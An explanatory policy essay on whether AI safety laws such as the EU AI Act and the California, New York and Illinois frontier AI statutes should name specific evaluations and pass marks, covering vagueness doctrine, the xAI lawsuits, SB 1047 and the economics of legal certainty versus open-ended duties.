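# Should Laws Name the Tests AI Developers Must Run? Legal Certainty, Compliance Costs and False Precision

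## What does it mean for a law to specify an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help carry out a cyberattack. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run many such tests before a release. Since 2024, lawmakers have begun to make this testing a legal duty, first in the European Union's AI Act and then in state laws in California, New York and Illinois. All four laws affect how developers assess dangerous capabilities, but none names a test developers must run. Whether laws should name tests, and whether they should also set the scores models must achieve, depends partly on legal considerations and partly on how much anyone can learn from the tests.

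To test a model's cyber capability, for example, a tester might set up a small network of computers, cut off from the internet, that has a security weakness. The tester hides a short string of text in a file that the model can open only by breaking in, then gives the model a command line, network-scanning software, and a time limit. The model solves the task if it returns the string. Its score is the share of forty such tasks that it solves, each on a different network.

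That score depends on the testing method as well as the model. Suppose the model solves ten of the forty tasks when it gets one attempt at each, and eighteen when it gets five attempts and any success counts. Better instructions or extra training on hacking problems might raise the score further. This work is called elicitation, and it uses prompting, tools and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) to bring out a model's full ability. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the appendix on elicitation in the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers. The appendix requires elicitation that matches the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. Its examples include the amount of computing the model may use while it answers and the "scaffolding", or surrounding software, that lets it act in steps.

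So two developers can run the same forty tasks and report scores that nobody can sensibly compare. A named test is a test or metric that a law, regulation or technical standard identifies specifically enough that two developers would run the same one. A technical standard is a document from a standards body, such as ISO, that sets out how to do something. A statute that gives only a benchmark's title does not name a test in this sense, because the statute, or a document it refers to, must also fix the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring.

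### Five levels of specificity

Laws can settle more or less of this. Most of the range fits on a scale of five levels, here with an invented clause for each:

1. A duty of reasonable care: "A developer shall take reasonable care to prevent its models from causing catastrophic harm."
2. A duty to test by adequate methods: "Before release, a developer shall test each model for dangerous capabilities by methods that reflect the state of the art."
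3. A duty to publish and follow one's own test plan: "A developer shall publish a plan for testing its models and shall comply with it."
4. A named test: "Before release, a developer shall run Cyber Test A under the conditions in Annex 1 and report the score to the regulator."
5. A named test with a pass mark: "A developer shall not release a model that solves more than 20 per cent of Cyber Test A under the conditions in Annex 1."

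An open-ended testing duty requires developers to test adequately, reasonably or to the state of the art, without specifying which tests to run. A duty of reasonable care that doesn't mention testing has the same effect, because a developer that never tested would struggle to show that it had taken care.

The duty to publish and follow a plan is harder to classify. Developers can choose their tests when they write the plan, but they are bound to it fairly strictly once it is published. Two companies under the same statute can therefore have to run quite different tests, and the one that promised more has more commitments it could breach.

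A pass mark is the score on a named test that separates compliance from breach. For dangerous capabilities, the pass mark is a maximum, so a developer complies if its model doesn't score above it. Eliciting the model's abilities poorly therefore makes it easier to comply, unless the law also specifies how to elicit them.

How specific a rule is and who writes it are separate choices. If a legislature puts a figure in the statute itself, changing it usually takes another statute. California did this with the definitions that determine which companies its law covers. Earlier drafts would have let the state's attorney general revise them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but in the final version a state department only recommends changes to the legislature.

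A regulator can fill in the detail instead. New York has given a new office in its Department of Financial Services power to make rules "as needed" to implement its act, but the additions mentioned in the relevant section concern reporting and publication, so it is not clear that the office could order a particular test. Standards bodies can also write the detail. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre described in 2024 how the European bodies CEN and CENELEC were drafting standards for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, a separate category from frontier models. Once the EU has officially published such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply. Finally, the developer can write the detail itself, which is how the American state laws mostly work.

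### Where the current laws sit

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a "frontier AI framework", according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute ties catastrophic risk to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model.

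California's frontier AI law does not require an assessment to take the form of any particular test. As Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, the company chooses its standards and methods, and the law then requires it to follow them. A company that breaches its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The phrase "due care" appears only in the legislature's opening findings, where it creates no duty.

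New York's law now requires nearly the same thing as California's. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a rule close to the reasonable-care end of the scale. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The replacement text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such prohibition. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must publish and comply with a framework that "describes in detail how" it "handles" the same ten matters as in California. California's statute lacks the words "in detail", and New York's attorney general and courts will have to decide how much they add. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE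 Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they were, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* returns to California's verb, "approaches". Its framework duty begins on 1 January 2028. From the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must each year "retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of its compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies this as the first such mandate in any state. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The act names no test for the auditor to run, so on testing, the audit largely compares the developer's conduct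 with its own plan.

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act belongs at the adequate-methods level but leans towards named tests. It applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models, which carry risks of large-scale harm specific to them. Providers must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The word "standardised" presupposes a protocol that more than one company uses, but the article does not identify one.

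The Code of Practice supplies some of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test. The Code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) stresses that a company may show compliance with the Act by other appropriate means.

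Even so, the Code does not name a test. Signatories commit to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", in the text reproduced as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Code gives examples of methods, including question-and-answer sets, simulations and studies of how much a model helps a human user. Signatories also define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. In effect, each company sets its own pass mark and must justify it to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

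### Who has to comply

The three American laws share two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and had gross revenues, including its affiliates' revenues, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The framework duty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company over the compute threshold need not publish a test plan. It must still report serious safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses.

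The European threshold is ten times lower and takes no account of revenue. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", so its developer must meet the Article 55 duties. The Commission can also designate other models, amend the threshold, or add benchmarks for classifying models. A named test could therefore enter EU law as one of these benchmarks, but it would help decide which models are covered and would not by itself settle whether a developer had tested them properly.

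Compute is an imperfect stand-in for danger. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models might cross the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. Singer and Phillips-Robins have the opposite worry about California's law, that more efficient training could produce risky models that stay under its 10²⁶ threshold.

Each law uses exact numbers to define whom it covers but leaves the testing itself largely to judgement. California's legislature also set out what makes a good threshold. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will apply, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Advocates of named tests want the testing duty to have much the same qualities.

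### The claims on each side

Supporters of naming specific tests argue first that people bound by a law should be able to tell in advance what it requires and how officials will apply it, which lawyers call legal certainty. The phrase "state of the art" gives a developer little guidance on which tests to run. In the United States, this objection can be raised under the constitutional void-for-vagueness doctrine, which invalidates a law that gives no fair notice or invites arbitrary enforcement.

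Hochul is the most prominent official to have made a version of this complaint about a frontier AI bill. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But she was asking for clearer duties in general, and the amendments she obtained do not name a test.

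Advocates also expect clear duties to cost less. A company that is unsure what the law requires, and faces a large penalty for breaking it, may spend more on compliance than it has to. The law firm AKD makes a related argument for the EU's Code in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, telling providers that signing will reduce their administrative burden and bring more legal certainty than other routes to compliance.

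Another argument for naming tests is that it is fairer to small developers. A large company can hire lawyers and evaluation specialists to work out what an adequate test would be, but a small one would rather be told which test to run. This argument is stronger in Europe, because the revenue threshold already exempts small companies from the American framework duties, while the European Code offers smaller firms only "simplified ways of compliance".

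Finally, a law that names a test is easier to enforce. An attorney general can use a developer's records to show that it never ran Cyber Test A, but showing that its methods were inadequate requires expert witnesses and a theory of what counts as adequate.

The main objection is that naming a test invites false precision, which means treating a score as a more exact measure of risk than the evidence allows. Under the hypothetical 20 per cent rule above, a developer may release a model that scores 19 per cent but not one that scores 21. Yet the second model may not be more dangerous, and a few more attempts per task could reverse the order of the scores.

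John Bailey, who opposes prescriptive rules, argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that lawmakers should begin with compulsory disclosure because AI changes "faster than prescriptive rules can track". His concern is that rules go out of date, which is slightly different from the concern about measurement, though an outdated test will still produce a precise-looking number. The EU's Code comes closer to the measurement concern by requiring signatories to add a safety margin that allows for "under-elicitation of model evaluations" and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. It also requires open-ended testing alongside any fixed set of tasks, to look for behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

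## Are open-ended testing duties too vague to be lawful?

Open-ended testing duties are probably not too vague to be lawful, at least in the United States. For more than a century, judges there have upheld business laws that rely on words like "reasonable", and most of the exceptions were criminal statutes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought the two lawsuits over AI laws that come closest to the question. The only ruling on vagueness in those cases so far, a preliminary one, went against the company.

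### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which comes from the due process clauses of the US Constitution, a law can be too vague in two ways. It can fail to give fair notice, meaning that an ordinary person who reads it can't tell what it forbids or requires. It can also invite arbitrary enforcement by being "so standardless that it authorizes or encourages seriously discriminatory enforcement", a Supreme Court phrase that xAI (2026) quoted against a California law.

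The second defect, arbitrary enforcement, can matter more than the first. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people wandering the streets to show police "credible and reliable" identification, mainly because each officer could decide what counted. Under an open-ended testing duty, an attorney general could similarly sue one developer over methods that its rivals also use.

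Courts apply the doctrine more strictly to some kinds of law than to others. The leading case is *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), in which an Illinois shop that sold smoking accessories challenged a village ordinance before anyone had enforced it. The ordinance required a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Supreme Court upheld it, explaining that economic regulation faces a looser test because businesses can be expected to read the law before they act and can often ask the regulator what it means. Courts also tolerate more imprecision when the penalties are civil, because the consequences of a wrong guess are less severe than when they are criminal. They are strictest when a law threatens a constitutional right such as free speech.

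On most of these factors, the frontier AI laws are easy to defend. The American framework duties carry civil penalties and fall only on large companies, which have lawyers. The free speech factor is harder for the states, because a law that makes a company publish its test plan compels speech. Such a transparency law could face a stricter vagueness test than a law that simply told developers to test adequately, which would regulate conduct, even though the transparency law is usually less burdensome.

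Under *Hoffman Estates*, a company that sued before any enforcement also had to show that the law was vague in all its applications, at least where no protected speech was at stake. The Court relaxed this rule in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), saying that a provision can be void even if some conduct plainly falls within it. But a company whose own conduct clearly breaks a law still usually can't defeat it by arguing that it is unclear for others. A developer that ran no dangerous-capability tests at all would therefore struggle to object that "adequate" is hard to define.

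### Matters of degree

The classic defence of open-ended wording is Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's opinion in *Nash v. United States* (1913). The defendants faced criminal charges under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, which the Supreme Court had read two years earlier as forbidding only unreasonable restraints of trade. They argued that nobody should go to prison because a jury later disagreed with them about what was reasonable. Holmes replied that the law often makes a person's fate depend on "estimating rightly, that is, as the jury subsequently estimates it, some matter of degree". If that is acceptable in a criminal case, a civil duty to test adequately is probably acceptable too.

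The Court still struck down some laws of this type after *Nash*. In *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914), Holmes wrote the opinion striking down a Kentucky antitrust rule that forbade combinations from moving a price away from its "real value", roughly what the goods would have fetched under normal market conditions. Sellers would have had to guess the prices in a market that did not exist. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery* (1921), the Court threw out a wartime statute that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, so a law that uses a reasonableness standard can still be too vague.

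*Johnson* offers a way to reconcile these cases. The Court struck down a clause in a federal sentencing law that required judges to imagine the "ordinary case" of a crime and estimate its risk, but it saw no general problem with applying a phrase like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

A duty to test adequately is mostly on the safe side of this line, because a court can look at the tests a developer actually ran and ask experts whether they were good enough. A ban on releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", like the one New York removed from its RAISE Act, is somewhat more open to a vagueness challenge, because the court would have to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. That challenge would probably fail too, since regulators of chemicals and nuclear plants estimate the risk of accidents that have never occurred,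 but it is stronger than the complaint that "reasonable" has no meaning.

### Why "reasonable care" usually survives

"Reasonable care" comes from negligence law, which lets people recover damages for harm that someone else carelessly caused. It means the care that a reasonably prudent person would take in the same circumstances. Courts have applied it to railways, surgeons and drivers since the nineteenth century. A company can learn a good deal from those decisions about how a judge will reason, but not which test to run.

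Judge Learned Hand put the reasoning into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

When a precaution reduces the probability of an incident without eliminating it, P is the size of the reduction. Suppose a round of expert testing costs $2 million and would cut the chance of a $1 billion incident by one percentage point. The testing would avoid an expected loss of $10 million, so a developer that skips it is negligent. If it would cut the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected saving is $1 million and the developer may skip it. A developer that can't tell which figure is closer to the truth knows how a court will judge its decision, but not whether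 skipping the testing would be negligent.

A developer also can't rely on copying its competitors. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible even though most tug operators didn't supply radios either, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a court could find that every leading AI developer was testing too little.

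The closest precedent for AI testing may be a cybersecurity case, *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). After hackers broke into the hotel company's systems three times, the Federal Trade Commission sued under a statute that bans "unfair" business practices and doesn't mention computer security. Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of which security measures the law required. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the company was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute, which called for weighing costs against benefits. The Commission didn't need to publish a list of required measures first.

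In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, later refused to enforce a Commission order requiring a medical laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" data security programme. Disobeying such an order can bring heavy penalties, but this one did not require LabMD to do or stop doing anything specific. So even if an open-ended testing duty is valid, a regulator might still have to name the missing tests when it orders a developer to comply.

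### What EU law asks of a penalty

The closest EU equivalent of the American doctrine is the principle of legal certainty, which the Court of Justice applies more strictly when a breach carries a penalty. In *Könecke* (1984), the court held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. The Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbids punishing people for conduct that was not an offence at the time.

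Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the testing duty. The duty requires testing in accordance with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which is not an obviously clear basis for a fine that large.

But the Court accepts that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to assess the consequences of what they do, especially if they are professionals, who are used to being careful. It applied this principle in *AC-Treuhand* (2015), which concerned a consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels in the plastics additives business. The Court rejected the consultancy's argument that it could not have foreseen a fine under competition rules because it did not trade in the products itself. "State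 of the art" is also familiar wording in Europe, because the General Data Protection Regulation has long used it for security measures.

A challenge to a particular fine therefore looks more promising than an attack on Article 55 as a whole. A provider would have a serious complaint if it had followed the Commission's published guidance and was then fined for omitting a test that no guidance had mentioned. Blaming the wording would not give a provider a serious complaint if it had done little testing.

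### xAI against California

Only one of xAI's two cases has produced a ruling on vagueness, and it concerns disclosure rather than testing. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve listed topics such as the sources of the data and when the developer collected it. xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI’s bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI published a limited summary the next day and argued that full compliance would require more.

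In its motion for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case, xAI complained that the statute doesn't define "dataset" or "data point". It had no way to know, it said, whether its summaries "must be 100 words or 100 pages". The list of topics was also non-exhaustive, so a company that covered all twelve might still have left something out. And the law refers in one place to data used to "train" a model and in another to data used in its "development", which could be a much larger set. Faced with this, the motion argued, developers might disclose more than the law required. (That is a claim about over-compliance, and it could be true of a law that is entirely constitutional.)

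Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he conceded that "high-level summary" is "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but found that the list after it supplied the detail. He noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint and had not alleged that the industry found the term ambiguous. As for the list being non-exhaustive, he relied on a Ninth Circuit precedent that criteria are not vague merely because they lack a set of factors. An incomplete list therefore probably does not make a law too vague either.

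Other objections failed because xAI had not tied them to its own situation. It asked, for example, whether it would have to make disclosures for systems licensed from other companies, but did not allege that it had any. Bernal treated the challenge as being to the law as applied to xAI, although the company's motion had also challenged the statute on its face. He put off the question about "training" and "development" until there was evidence of what the legislature intended and how the industry uses the words.

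Bernal decided that the record was too thin to show that xAI would probably win, and he said that later evidence might change the result, so the order is weaker than a finding that AB 2013 is clear. The order also gives only indirect support to a bare duty of adequate testing, which lacks AB 2013's list of twelve topics. The precedent about criteria without factors is more useful to defenders of such a duty.

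xAI appealed, and still argues that the law is too vague. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The district court has paused its own proceedings in the meantime, but the duty to publish remains in force. Since the appeal is about temporary relief, even a win for xAI might not settle whether the statute is constitutional.

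### xAI against Colorado

Colorado's case looked like a better test of this question. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026), the state's SB 24-205 required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. That duty is similarly open-ended, although it concerned discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026. Its six constitutional claims included one under the Due Process Clause, the source of the vagueness doctrine, and others about free speech, interstate commerce and equal protection.

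The US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side on 24 April, but on equal protection grounds rather than vagueness. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reported the department's argument that the law would push developers to discriminate by race, sex and religion. A civil rights statute that covers equal protection cases gave the department the right to intervene. Its involvement therefore adds little to the argument that "reasonable care" is too vague.

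Three days later the court paused the dispute with both sides' agreement. Under the order reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, Weiser may not start enforcement or an investigation over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to request that injunction until 28 days after Colorado finishes its rules implementing the law. The order also covers any replacement statute from the same legislative session.

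On 14 May, Colorado repealed SB 24-205 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which requires compliance from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The old law had been due to take effect on 30 June, so no developer had to meet its duty of reasonable care. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the attorney general scheduled a hearing on the new rules for 26 October. By mid-November the lawsuit Mills mentions was still open, with no motion for an injunction on its docket.

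No judge has ruled on xAI's objection to "reasonable care", and perhaps none will. The company can amend its complaint to attack the new statute, but its old argument carries over only if that statute imposes a similar duty. The parties agreed to pause the Colorado case, so it is not evidence that courts find such duties too vague.

### The dispute over SB 1047

The best-known argument about vague AI testing duties concerned California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed that September. The bill would have made developers of the largest models write safety protocols and assess whether their models could cause mass casualties or comparably severe harm. Opponents said that nobody could interpret these duties. But the text changed a great deal before the veto, so the critics were not all responding to the same version.

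The introduced version relied on a "positive safety determination", in which a developer would conclude, sometimes before training began, that a model would not have a hazardous capability. The developer would have had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, objected within days that developers can't know what a model will be able to do before they train it. This is a strong objection, but it is more about impossibility than vagueness, because the duty was fairly clear but a developer might have had no honest way to meet it.

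By the summer, the bill's central phrase was "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, wrote to Wiener in early August that the science of AI safety was still immature and that the bill relied on testing methods and guidance that did not yet exist. Her letter comes closest to arguing that the bill was too vague. In auditing, "reasonable assurance" means a high level of confidence, but no line of negligence cases explained how much assurance a developer would need about a catastrophe.

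Not everyone who found the bill's duties troublesome wanted the legislature to name tests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had also asked for changes in July, but it wanted a less prescriptive bill. It argued that the state should mostly hold companies responsible when inadequate precautions led to a disaster, and should not dictate those precautions while the field was still working out good practice.

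Wiener's August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", removed the perjury provision and dropped a proposed new regulator, so criticism of the earlier wording may not apply to the amended bill. OpenAI still opposed the bill, but mainly because it thought frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Newsom's veto message did not rest on vagueness either. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

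Wiener and his supporters replied to the vagueness charge that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care in tort. This reply nearly settles the constitutional question, because juries apply that standard every week and it can hardly be too vague for a company with lawyers. It is weaker as an argument that the bill would have changed little. In a negligence case, the court starts from an injury and asks which precaution would have prevented it. A duty to test before release applies even when nothing has gone wrong, so there is no accident to show which test was missing. A RAND primer on tort liability for AI, published the same month as the amendments, also concluded that developers already faced considerable liability but that courts' treatment of AI development remained substantially uncertain.

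### Unconstitutional or merely expensive

People on both sides of these disputes tend to confuse the claim that a duty is unconstitutionally vague with the claim that it is costly to interpret. If a judge finds the duty unconstitutionally vague, the law is struck down. A state can win by showing that the words have enough settled meaning to guide a well-advised company and restrain an official. The cost of interpretation is a matter of degree, and a statute can be very costly to interpret without being close to unconstitutionally vague.

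The two claims also rest on different evidence. xAI wrote that it couldn't tell whether a summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages, which is a real problem for whoever has to draft the summary. Bernal held only that this problem probably didn't make the law void, so his order left it unsolved. Governor Hochul's complaint that the RAISE Act was not specific enough is also best read as a practical one, since she signed the act.

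Most open-ended testing duties would probably survive a vagueness challenge, so a legislature doesn't need to name a test to keep its law constitutional. It can also make the duty easier to follow without naming a test, as Wiener did when he replaced an unfamiliar phrase with an old one. Anyone who wants the statute to specify the test has to argue that the remaining uncertainty harms developers or the public more than a badly chosen test would.

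## Why would an unclear duty cost more than a clear one?

An unclear duty can cost more than a clear one because every company it covers has to pay for advice on what it means. Companies that are still unsure may then spend the wrong amount on testing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that if a law were unclear about which models it covered, some companies would do more than it required, others would mistakenly do too little, and the public would pay for extra enforcement and litigation. Economic models of law sometimes support naming tests, but the case is weaker for frontier developers than for large groups of similar businesses.

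### Paying once or paying every time

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared laws that settle the details in advance with laws that leave them to a court or regulator afterwards. (The "standards" in the title are open-ended duties, not technical standards.) A precise law costs more to draft, because someone has to do the research first. An open-ended one costs more to use, because each company has to predict how a court will read it, and the court then has to work out the answer for itself. The legislature pays for the drafting once, but the cost of interpretation comes up every time someone applies the law. Considering these costs alone, precision pays when

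N × S > D

where N is the number of times people apply the law, S is the saving each time and D is the extra cost of drafting.

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives waste disposal as an example. Many small dry cleaners use similar fluids and can't easily find out how these affect the water supply, so a regulator should tell them how to dispose of the fluids. Writing similar instructions for a chemical that hardly anyone uses may not be worth the effort.

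Suppose that developing a named AI test and writing it into law would cost $20 million more than drafting an open-ended duty. (All the figures here are invented.) If the test saved ten frontier developers $500,000 each per year on lawyers and consultants, the total saving would be $5 million a year. The savings would exceed the extra cost only if the test stayed in use for more than four years, which is a long time for a test of models that change every few months.

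Now suppose the law covers ten thousand businesses that use AI to screen job applicants. Each saves $5,000 a year, a hundredth as much as a frontier developer, but together they save $50 million. These savings cover the cost of drafting the law in less than five months.

Kaplow points out that a law can guide many decisions even if few disputes reach a court, so counting lawsuits would understate N. A frontier developer applies a testing duty whenever it prepares a release, so N could exceed ten a year, although the developer can presumably reuse much of the advice it bought the first time.

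Companies are also more likely to obey a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. For frontier developers, better compliance could be worth more than the savings on legal fees. If a clear test cut the ten developers' combined annual chance of a $1 billion incident by one percentage point, it would be worth $10 million a year, twice what they save on legal advice. This benefit depends on the test being a good one.

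Defenders of open-ended duties often say that a court can fit them to the facts of each case, while a precise rule treats different cases alike. Kaplow replies that a court with limited time may consider fewer factors than a detailed regulation includes, and that any subtlety in its decision affects behaviour only if companies could have predicted it.

### Too much testing or too little

Legal advice seldom removes all the uncertainty. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) analysed how companies respond to what remains, and *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) added a formal model. They found that uncertainty can lead a company to take less care, because it might escape a penalty anyway, or more care, because each extra precaution makes a court more likely to clear it completely.

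Suppose a developer spends x on testing and pays a penalty, L, if x is below a minimum that a court sets later. The developer wants to minimize its total expected cost. If it knows the minimum will be $15 million and L is larger than that, it will spend exactly $15 million, because spending more gains it nothing and spending less means paying the penalty.

If the line could fall anywhere between $5 million and $25 million, with every point equally likely, the chance of a penalty for a developer that spends between those amounts is (25 − x)/20. Its expected cost, in millions of dollars, is

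x + L × (25 − x)/20

A developer that spends less than $5 million is certain to pay the penalty. The results for two sizes of penalty are:

| Spending on testing | Chance of a penalty | Expected cost if L is $100m | Expected cost if L is $18m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $100m | $18m |
| $5m | 100% | $105m | $23m |
| $15m | 50% | $65m | $24m |
| $20m | 25% | $45m | $24.5m |
| $25m | 0% | $25m | $25m |

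With a $100 million penalty, the developer spends $25 million under the unclear law, $10 million more than under the clear one. Beyond the first $5 million, each extra million lowers the chance of a penalty by five percentage points and so saves an expected $5 million. With an $18 million penalty, each extra million saves only $900,000, so the cheapest choice is to spend nothing. Under the clear law, the same developer facing the same $18 million penalty would spend $15 million on testing.

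The developer switches from spending nothing to spending $25 million when the penalty reaches $25 million, partly because every position of the line is equally likely. If the probability instead rises steadily to a peak at $15 million and then falls, a developer facing a $100 million penalty spends $24 million, while one facing an $18 million penalty still spends nothing. The court's errors don't cancel out in either version of the example, even though it is as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Calfee and Craswell also show that a company that dislikes risk has a stronger incentive to over-comply.

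For laws with low penalty caps, the main danger is therefore too little testing. Under California's cap, a developer that cared only about a single penalty would spend at most $1 million to avoid it, however clear the law was. In practice, the risk of multiple violations, a negligence suit after an accident or lost customers could justify more testing. But the penalty alone can't explain much over-compliance in California, and naming a test wouldn't make the penalty a stronger deterrent.

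Over-compliance is more plausible in the EU, where a fine of 3 per cent would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Weak enforcement would reduce the effect. If the regulator investigated only one developer in five, the expected cost of a $100 million penalty would be $20 million, and the developer in the example would again spend nothing.

A legislature can also correct a company's incentives by changing the penalty instead of clarifying the duty. In the example, the developer pays the same amount whether it misses the line by $1 or by $10 million. Calfee and Craswell show that the incentive to over-comply disappears if the penalty starts at zero and grows with the shortfall. If the developer instead paid $2 for every $1 its spending fell short of the court's line, its cheapest choice would be to spend $15 million, the same as under the clear law. The EU's fines work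 at least partly this way, because the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of a breach when it sets the amount.

Even so, the developer would prefer the clear law. Under the $2 penalty, it spends $15 million on testing and also expects to pay $5 million in fines, because the line may turn out to be higher than it guessed. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* similarly finds that greater uncertainty leaves companies worse off when penalties rise with the size of the breach. In a draft of the article, Baker and Raskolnikov use their analysis to explain why large, well-advised companies lobby for clearer rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. A developer's request for clarity is therefore not good evidence that the unclear law makes it test too much. It may be testing the right amount but want to avoid other costs of uncertainty, such as the expected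 fines.

*Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* finds that companies can also gain from uncertainty if they act only after a cautious regulator has approved their plans. But none of the frontier laws discussed so far requires developers to get approval for each release, so this result has little bearing on those laws.

### When companies know more than the regulator

A regulator that wants to set a requirement in advance also has to know what compliance will cost, and companies usually know more about this than the regulator does. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models this problem. Its example is a regulator that wants banks to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, but only if this isn't too expensive for them.

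The regulator can fix a requirement at the start, or it can tell the banks to take due care, watch what they do and then set one requirement for all of them. Under the second approach, banks that can raise capital cheaply may do so straight away while the others wait, and the regulator learns roughly how many banks are in each group. The disadvantage is that some banks guess the eventual requirement wrongly and have to adjust.

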